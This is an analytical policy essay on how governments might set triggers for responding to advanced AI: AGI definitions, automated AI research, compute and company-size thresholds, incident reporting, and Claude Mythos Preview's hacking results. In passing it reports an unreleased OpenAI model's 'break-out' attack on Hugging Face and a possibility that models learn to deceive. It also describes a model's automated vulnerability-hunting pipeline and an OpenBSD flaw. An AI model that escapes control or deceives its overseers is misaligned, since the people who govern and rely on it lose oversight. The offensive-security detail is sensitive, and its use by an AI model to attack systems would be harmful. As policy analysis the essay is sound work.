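The essay claims that AI agents will not threaten humanity's existence until they are at least as good as humans at strategy, and that the threat will probably follow soon after. Weaknesses in other areas won't protect people, because an agent that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade someone to do it. An agent could therefore be extremely dangerous while failing most definitions of AGI, and an impressive scientific model with no grasp of people might be much less dangerous.

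The author admits that the idea is as vague as other milestones but thinks it is closer to the central problem. One reader of the essay objects that people will have AI advisers too, so the best human groups will improve and the standard will keep moving. The author accepts this but expects that AI agents could copy most of the improvements. Another reader objects that a clever agent on a laptop, without money, could do very little. The author replies that strategic ability includes having the resources to act, so the laptop agent would not count.

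That reply makes the idea difficult to use as a trigger. A model could cross the threshold without changing at all if someone gave it control of a large company, so a government would have to monitor every important deployment as well as test the model. Testers also can't wait years to learn whether an agent's long-term plan has succeeded. And an agent that had already outmanoeuvred the best human organisations might outmanoeuvre the government too. The proposal is more useful as advice to test persuasion and long-term planning, which a list of weapons leaves out.

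### From Pentagon warnings to a committee

In a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall argues that Washington should prepare for two races at once (Beall, 2025). One is with China for economic and military supremacy. The other is "against our own creations", because a country could win the first race and still lose control of the AI it built.

He wants classified tests that focus on weaponisation and loss of control, along with early warning of foreign AGI programmes and of "capability jumps" that could destabilise the world. He also wants the armed forces to prepare for attacks on American AI projects, including raids by special forces, hypersonic strikes and the assassination of researchers. These plans fit Mitre's fifth problem, since an adversary that feared losing the race might attack whether or not AGI was near.

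Beall thought the country might have only three years, but he offered no test results or calculation for that figure. His proposal also mixes the two approaches. The classified tests for weaponisation are tests for particular dangers, and only the warning of capability jumps depends on general capability. That warning still needs a measure and a threshold, because Beall didn't specify how big a jump would have to be.

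Congress has gone furthest in writing into law the view that government should act on general capability. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee that heard from Mitre in March 2025, introduced *S. 2604* (2025) four months later, a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department. By December, House and Senate negotiators had put a version into the annual defence bill and renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) still described it as a committee on AGI.

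The law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), told the department to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and the members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Its main duties are to:

- write policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that now exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
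- forecast technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models and agents to brain-inspired computing;
- assess how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI, and prepare defences;
- work out how AI would affect military commanders, including whether humans could override it.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

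As Lawfare points out, the law doesn't define AGI. This omission may do little harm to a planning body, because its members can study several kinds of advanced AI without choosing between definitions. But the law could not serve as a trigger, because it contains no measure of AGI, sets no threshold, and doesn't require the department to do anything if AGI is reached.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the department had set up the committee on time or that it had met. They add that this isn't necessarily cause for concern, since the law doesn't require the department to announce either event. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and depending on when it started, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could force the department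 to prepare for AGI or could become a box-ticking exercise, depending on how much effort its senior members put in.

To keep the committee's work moving, Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary in March 2026 for a briefing on it within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to study who influences Chinese AI, how China secures its laboratories and what sabotage of frontier models might look like. The department could answer these specific intelligence questions without defining AGI.

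Other parts of the Pentagon have also struggled with staffing. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). In November 2026, the department renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but kept its mission the same (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

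The Federation of American Scientists' January 2026 report on its Capitol roundtable shows that people in Washington outside the Pentagon are considering the case for acting on general capability. The speakers described AGI in competing ways, which shows why this interest has not yet produced a trigger for a national security response.

### The feedback loop in AI research

Automated AI research offers a way around the problem of defining AGI. A company can record who designed an experiment, how long it took and how much the resulting model improved, while nobody can directly observe "general intelligence". Bengio describes AI research as the skill that could "unlock all others", because it feeds back on itself:

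1. A company trains a model that can do some of its AI research.
2. It runs many copies of the model, which write code, carry out experiments and find better training methods.
3. It uses those methods to train a better model.
4. The better model takes over more of the research, and the cycle starts again.

The second step matters because running a copy of a model takes much less compute than training it. Bengio estimates that the tens of thousands of chips needed to train such a model could then run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers.

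Automated AI research doesn't necessarily get faster with each generation of models. Suppose a generation takes 12 months to develop and each new model doubles the speed of research. If each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the last, every generation will still take 12 months. If it takes one and a half times as much work, the next generation will take 9 months and the one after that less than 7. If it takes three times as much, the next generation will take 18 months. Adding researchers, human or artificial, also does little to speed up experiments that are waiting for computing time.

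Scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026), but leading companies now use AI throughout their research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies identify key risks, including self-improving AI, and notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States evaluate related abilities. A government that made automated AI research a trigger could build on these policies and evaluations.

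In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress think tank. They consider "pacing" too vague to be a policy and propose an if-then rule. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and computing power to safer work.

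The Institute for Progress report argues that automated research matters for security because it could bring dangers much sooner and reduce human oversight of the models under development. The first reason connects this trigger to Frazier's list. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and in the most worrying scenario, jumps of that size would occur every week or even every day. Defenders who could adapt to one new model a year could not keep up. A company could also keep its best models private and gain a large advantage over everyone else in hacking or persuasion.

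The proposal covers more of the four parts of a trigger than the call to act on AGI does. It specifies something to measure and a general kind of response. It doesn't set the thresholds, but would have the US testing centre at NIST draft them with advice from companies and outside experts. Fist and colleagues don't think today's level of automation justifies the response, but they want the government and the companies to work out the rule before it is needed.

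This rule would apply to research inside a company, which may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. A test at release would come too late to cover that period.

### What the measurements show

According to Fist and colleagues, research needs at least two kinds of ability. One is software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments. The other is "research taste", or deciding which experiments are worth running.

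The evidence is better for software. Researchers measure a model's progress there by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Fist and colleagues estimate that this horizon doubles roughly every seven months, which is close to the long-run average. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from the testing organisation METR, gives a doubling time of only about three months for the period since 2024. Fist and colleagues also cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

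For research taste, they cite an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Over five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. But this was only one problem, and Anthropic both chose it and reported the results. The problem also had a numerical score, which makes it easier for a model to tell whether an idea has worked, and much research doesn't provide that kind of feedback.

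None of this establishes that AI progress as a whole has accelerated. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent speedup in its own measurements as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues think fully automating AI research might only maintain the current rate of progress if improvements are becoming harder to find. Data could also run short, or gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, might not carry over to work that is harder to check.

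OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. This is a dramatic change in habits, but the figures measure only how much researchers used the agents, and would be the same if half of the agents' work were useless.

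Anthropic comes closer to measuring who does the research. In September 2026, it reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In the same month, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the new model's abilities and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration, meaning two years of progress in one. Anthropic uses this measure to judge whether automation has really changed the pace of progress.

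The two findings are compatible. If a share *p* of a project's working time goes to tasks that AI makes *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over half of the working time, or more if it needed any time itself. This is only a rough guide to Anthropic's pace, since the company's percentage may not correspond to hours. Claude can also speed up work that people lead, and a company with many copies can start extra projects as well as finish existing ones sooner.

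The share of research led by AI could rise early enough to warn a government, but it might keep rising without any effect on security. A sustained acceleration is much better evidence that something important has happened, but it takes time to confirm. If progress doubled in speed and the company waited six months to be sure, it would already have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. A government might sensibly start closer inspection when the share rises and reserve any major response for signs of acceleration.

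The threshold level is also a matter of choice. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 experienced forecasters about progress accelerating to more than three times its recent rate. Google DeepMind has two levels, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, reports that Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. Nobody has shown that danger begins at any particular multiple, and where it begins surely depends on how fast defenders can adapt.

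### Only the companies can see the numbers

Outsiders can test a released model's hacking ability, but they can't observe how Anthropic divides work between Claude and its staff, or how much computing power OpenAI gives to AI-designed experiments. The companies choose the definitions, collect the data and decide what to publish, so one company's "26 percent" may not be comparable with another's.

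A trigger based on automated research would give companies a reason to understate their progress, just as one based on AGI declarations would. If automating more than 50 percent of research brought government attention, a company could ask an employee to approve each experiment and then describe the research as human-led without falsifying anything.

US law requires companies to disclose little about how far they have automated research, according to the Institute for Progress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but not information specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. OpenAI says it will stay open about progress towards self-improving AI even without a legal requirement, but it makes an exception for "security and proprietary information",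 which could cover most of what a government would want to know.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models in internal use, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, without prompting, shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. In June 2026, Senator Banks also asked the administration to consider self-improving AI in its voluntary tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Two months later, he raised the oversight of unreleased models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). He pointed out that it took several days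 for anyone to identify OpenAI's model as responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish figures on how much research AI does and how fast their models are improving, but they recommend against making this a legal duty. They would limit compulsory public disclosure to how companies manage the risks. This protects commercial secrets, but a government could have a threshold and no dependable right to the figures needed to tell whether it has been crossed. Their proposal for the NIST centre to place its own staff inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and internal models, would partly fill this gap. They suggest a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre and expect managing a response to automated research to take substantially more.

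Inspections of American companies would not show what Chinese laboratories were doing, so the Institute for Progress proposes that US intelligence agencies collect information on Chinese executives, researchers, computer systems and chip companies. The agencies might discover that a Chinese company had begun to rely heavily on AI systems to do its research, but they would be much less likely to obtain a reliable percentage. The government would therefore have to combine a precise threshold for American companies with a rough judgement about foreign ones.

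## The case for triggers based on compute, company size or incidents

If a company has no legal duties until a test shows that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to run the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise this objection to laws triggered by a model's capabilities. They add that dangerous capabilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which test results should cause alarm. Regulation is partly meant to help settle such questions, so they think it unwise to make a law apply only once they are settled. They would cautiously consider duties for a developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability.

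Their objection applies as much to measures of general capability and automated research as to tests of hacking. People who accept it look for triggers that officials can check without judging a model's capability, such as how much compute went into it, how much its developer spends or earns, or whether an incident has already occurred.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have decimals. Legal thresholds are based on the total number of these operations used in training, regardless of speed. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months.

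President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made 10^26 operations a prominent threshold by directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more computation than that. California legislators used the same number in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid mass casualties, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

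The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, and the Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about incentives. A developer above the threshold has a reason to test its model, because good evidence might free it from the extra duties, though it will prefer tests that make the model look harmless.

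Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so a government using it as a trigger could act before a dangerous model exists. The rule would cover few organisations, because few can afford such large training runs, and officials wouldn't have to agree on what counts as dangerous hacking. But Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research suggesting that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be catastrophic. Most supporters of SB 1047, which used that threshold, defended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

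OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, weakened even that rough connection. OpenAI trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, and its results improve with more computing time. This computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. The same model can therefore become more capable because a user pays for more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming.

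Later research has shown how far run-time computation can go. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which a new method of using run-time computation brought a small Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. (This Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive.) The Qwen model has about 4 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If a model of that size learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training would take

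6 × (4 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations,

which is less than a hundredth of the American threshold. Matching a larger model on reasoning problems doesn't prove that a small one is equally useful to an attacker, but a compute threshold would give officials no reason to check.

More efficient training causes a similar problem. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, and therefore still below the threshold, would match one that needs 8 × 10^26 today. Cheaper chips also let more companies exceed the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would exclude these companies, but it would also exclude more of the efficient models. The AI Act makes some allowance for this by requiring the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress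 makes that necessary, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

Even counting the operations is becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include:

- computation used to generate artificial training data;
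- training runs that failed and had to restart from an earlier point;
- later use of the model, if it keeps learning from that use;
- the training of an older model that discovered the new model's design.

Legislators could answer all of these questions, but states might answer them differently. A model could then exceed 10^26 operations under one state's law but not under another's, even though both set the same threshold.

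### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. In mid-2025 they thought five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems, and they expected this group to change much more slowly than its models.

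Some supporters of company-based triggers compare AI with finance. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions rarely make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, which is why American law often regulates the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

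Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Testing either one alone could miss the danger of combining them.

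Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and again before any decision likely to increase them substantially.

However, the sample law's definition of research still relies on the idea of human-level AI. Work counts as research only if it aims at a model with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This is easier to apply than a test for AGI, since a regulator would look at what a company is trying to build, and leading companies announce this. But a developer near the spending limit could argue that its goals were more modest.

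A company might also try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators in banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious. They worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to many smaller developers, and admit that they have no very good answer to this beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

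A spending trigger is also a poor guide to when to act, because a company that spends $1 billion a year will be over the threshold every year, whether or not its latest model is dangerous. The trigger can identify which companies a government should inspect and give it a legal right to information, which the proposals on automated research lacked. Officials would still need another way to recognize that an emergency had begun.

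### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois now use nearly the same test, which combines compute with company size. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

New York's original test for large developers was different. According to JD Supra, it covered those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. It also covered some models made by distillation, which uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the spending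 test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Revenue is easy to check, but it measures commercial success. A new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could spend heavily on frontier research without becoming a large developer under any of the three laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a laboratory, and New York's original test could have.

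The RAISE Act's definition of a model leaves another gap. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a specialised model for designing viruses might not count, however much computation its training took. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers.

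Illinois has gone further in checking compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The state's emergency management and homeland security agency will administer the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This is unusual for a transparency law, and it means officials who also plan for disasters could see the audits.

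Congress may adopt the same compute line. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed it, the government would get information about automated research, which compute alone can't measure, from developers that cross the compute line.

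### Waiting for an incident

An incident provides evidence that a compute count can't. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power station, officials don't need to estimate whether the model could do it. The obvious drawback is that they may learn this too late. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, tries to reduce the delay by including near misses. His employer, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published the proposal in April 2025. It would work as follows:

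1. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system doesn't threaten national security.
2. If any event "weakens a claim" in that argument, the developer treats it as an incident.
3. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
4. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed.
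5. The agency can then investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Suppose a developer has claimed that its system can't meaningfully help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise to intercept and alter communications at a critical facility. It then discovers that the system is coaching someone through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is now doubtful, so the developer must report the event even if the power stays on. Ortega prefers this rule to an existing OECD definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" harm. An employee without knowledge of electrical systems might struggle to judge quickly whether an event meets that definition, but could compare the event with a list of claims.

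Ortega bases his approach to near misses on other dangerous industries. In 2024, a US nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. His rapid-response phase also has precedents. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, and on 11 September 2001 aviation officials closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. For AI, he suggests 24-hour telephone lines and a short form describing the incident, its effects and the developer's response. The agency might then help electricity companies restore power, or bring together specialists in AI, biological weapons and pandemics.

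Ortega's approach still relies partly on capability thresholds. A claim that a system can't help a novice find software flaws is a claim about its capability, and the developer would support it with the same kind of test that Frazier's approach requires. Ortega adds continued checks of the claim against real events after release, so an incident can reveal something the original test missed.

The rule gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event can't weaken a claim they never made. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would make the duty harder to avoid but also less precise, because someone would have to decide what "unacceptable" means. He leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering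 Threats to National Security* (2025) describes an incident as something that "invalidates" the case by weakening a claim, which sounds like a higher standard.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a more serious gap. Ortega's regime covers systems that the public can use, and OpenAI had not released the models responsible. He notes that developers could also write national security cases for systems they use internally, and the attack is a strong reason to require this. The 24-hour deadline might not have helped much, since it starts only once an incident is discovered, and discovering this one took days. He also leaves open whether and how the regime would apply to open-weight models.

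The danger of waiting for an incident depends on the threat. Attackers may try many small intrusions before one causes a disaster, so hacking incidents can give useful warning. With biological weapons, the first unmistakable incident could be an outbreak. Ortega cites an estimate that the escape of a potential pandemic pathogen from a laboratory could kill tens of millions of people. A developer might catch a near miss earlier, in a suspicious conversation with a model, but only if it is looking for one, and Ortega doesn't specify how actively developers should monitor their users. Incident reporting therefore works better alongside advance testing than in place of it.

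Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for mandatory incident reporting as well as government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### Looking beyond the model

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that governance must cover more than the base model. Their June 2026 paper describes "non-model gains", improvements in what people can do with a model without any advance in the model itself. Sources of these gains include more computing time at run time and better tools. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone works out how to build a system like this, the method can spread freely even if the model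 remains private.

Gains can also come from restricted assets, such as secret software flaws, data on dangerous pathogens or military equipment. Developers don't have a government's classified information, so they can't test what their models would do with it. Officials who combined a model with that information might create a dangerous ability themselves, and a trigger that applied only to companies would miss it.

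The paper suggests several places to look for these gains:

- **Systems.** The maker of a coding agent that is much more capable than its underlying model could test the agent and add its own safeguards.
- **Companies.** A developer could require an extra internal review before it gives a model more run-time computation or new tools.
- **Agents.** Identification numbers and limits on access could help people trace and control groups of agents that interact.
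- **Cloud services.** A provider could investigate when a customer's computing use rises sharply and an automated filter also detects signs of misuse.

The New York law excludes companies that build on other developers' models, which shows why the suggestion about systems matters. But most such companies make ordinary products, and Goemans and colleagues accept that finding the few dangerous ones will be hard. Monitoring cloud customers raises privacy, cost and legal problems. It might also miss attackers whose computing use looks normal, and it would miss anyone running an open-weight model on private hardware.

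One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models would have controlled the systems too. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can reach dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems still depend on frontier models. They would keep rules on models and add to them. Google DeepMind would benefit if some responsibility moved from developers to other companies, but the examples of small models and third-party tools support the argument regardless.

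The paper doesn't propose a measurable threshold for any of this. It does suggest that testers would do better to ask what an actor with given resources could achieve with a model in a given time. A legislator could turn this question into a threshold by specifying the actor, the budget and the deadline. This would still be a capability threshold, but it would apply to a whole system.

### Whether security language weakens safety standards

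In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies use talk of an arms race and speculative catastrophes to replace established safety engineering with tests the companies design themselves. They call this redefinition of safety "safety revisionism".

In established practice, society first decides how much risk to tolerate, and engineers then show that a system meets that limit in a particular use. On one industrial scale, for example, a safety system at the highest level may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers have promised that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they have not defined a catastrophe or given a numerical limit. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that developers have borrowed the term "safety case", which traditionally means an argument that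 a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Ortega's national security case is open to the same complaint because it covers a general-purpose system that the public might use for almost anything.

They are most concerned about armed forces adopting AI. A high score on general puzzles is weak evidence that a model will identify targets correctly in a war. They criticize a Pentagon task force for evaluating models by their general capabilities when it could have used traditional military testing. If officials treat a model as safe because it is below a company's danger threshold, they may deploy one that would fail established standards.

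Supporters of capability triggers can reply that those standards were not written for the abilities that worry them. A military standard can establish whether a targeting system works reliably, but not whether a chatbot could help a stranger attack a substation, which even a reliable chatbot might do. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say there is no standard method for assessing "general" safety, because safety depends on the use. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on use won't deal with every danger, since a model may learn during training to deceive, and its users may be unable to detect this.

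Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and they accept that systematic tests of capability can be useful. The two kinds of assessment can therefore coexist if officials keep their purposes separate. A capability test can indicate that outsiders might misuse a model, but an army that wants to use the same model should still have to meet its existing safety standards. They also want public bodies to decide, through open deliberation, how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. A classified government threshold, such as the one for cyber abilities, would not meet that demand.

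The table compares these triggers with a test for a specific dangerous ability.

| Trigger | Clarity | Timeliness | Ease of evasion | Fit to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Depends on the test | Before release, if testers find it | Moderate: developers can avoid or weaken tests | Close |
| Training compute | High, but counting is getting harder | Before training | Moderate, and rising with efficiency | Loose |
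| Company size | High | Early, but gives no date for an emergency | Low for large firms; small ones fall outside | Loose for models, better for company security |
| Incident or near miss | High for actual harm, lower for near misses | Late for biology, often useful for hacking | Moderate: developers can claim little or fail to look | Close |
| Whole system | Low so far | Can follow changes after release | High with open-weight models | Close, if officials can find the system |

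## Whether dangerous abilities arrive before general intelligence

A government could use several of these triggers together but would still have to decide which to watch most closely. The choice depends partly on which abilities AI systems develop first. If a dangerous ability such as hacking develops early and on its own, officials should test for it directly, because a measure of general capability might hardly change. If hacking, biological knowledge and long-term planning improve together, officials might detect the danger sooner with a general measure.

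Much of the evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It was a general-purpose model, but it alarmed people because of its hacking ability, so both sides have used it to support their case.

### What Mythos Preview could do

A cyberattack usually takes two skills. The attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Mythos Preview could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Many of the vulnerabilities were "zero-days", flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about. The Anthropic team's method was simple:

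1. They put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet.
2. The model ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Many copies of the model each took a different file, starting with the most promising, and looked for a vulnerability.
4. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and wrote a report with a demonstration of any flaw it found.
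5. Another copy judged whether the flaw was real and important.

One of the flaws had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer acknowledged receiving a range of data, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was valid but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far outside the valid range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would then try to write to memory that wasn't there and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

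Mythos Preview improved most on Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 never got beyond the third of five levels of severity, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This is a striking example of uplift, although these engineers are not typical of the public.

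Anthropic made the model, ran the tests and had a commercial interest in impressive results. Outsiders couldn't check most of the findings in April, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had them. It also hired security contractors to review 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues also report some failures. For instance, Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that cloud providers use to keep customers' programs apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

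### Where the hacking skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of how it would release the model, also attributes them to coding and reasoning skills.

If this explanation is right, developers can produce a hacking model without setting out to build one. A government that monitored only projects with an obvious military or security purpose would have missed Mythos Preview. The explanation also makes it less likely that dangerous abilities will arrive separately from general ones, since the model that learned to write exploits was also Anthropic's most capable model overall.

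But a model "not explicitly trained" to hack could still have had a good deal of incidental training. Any model that learns from large amounts of code will probably have seen security flaws, the patches that fixed them and people's explanations of both. Outsiders can't tell how much this contributed without access to the training data. Coding is also much closer to hacking than history or medicine is. Writing an exploit is a kind of programming, with clear feedback because the target either crashes or doesn't. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, but weaker evidence that every dangerous ability rises with general intelligence.

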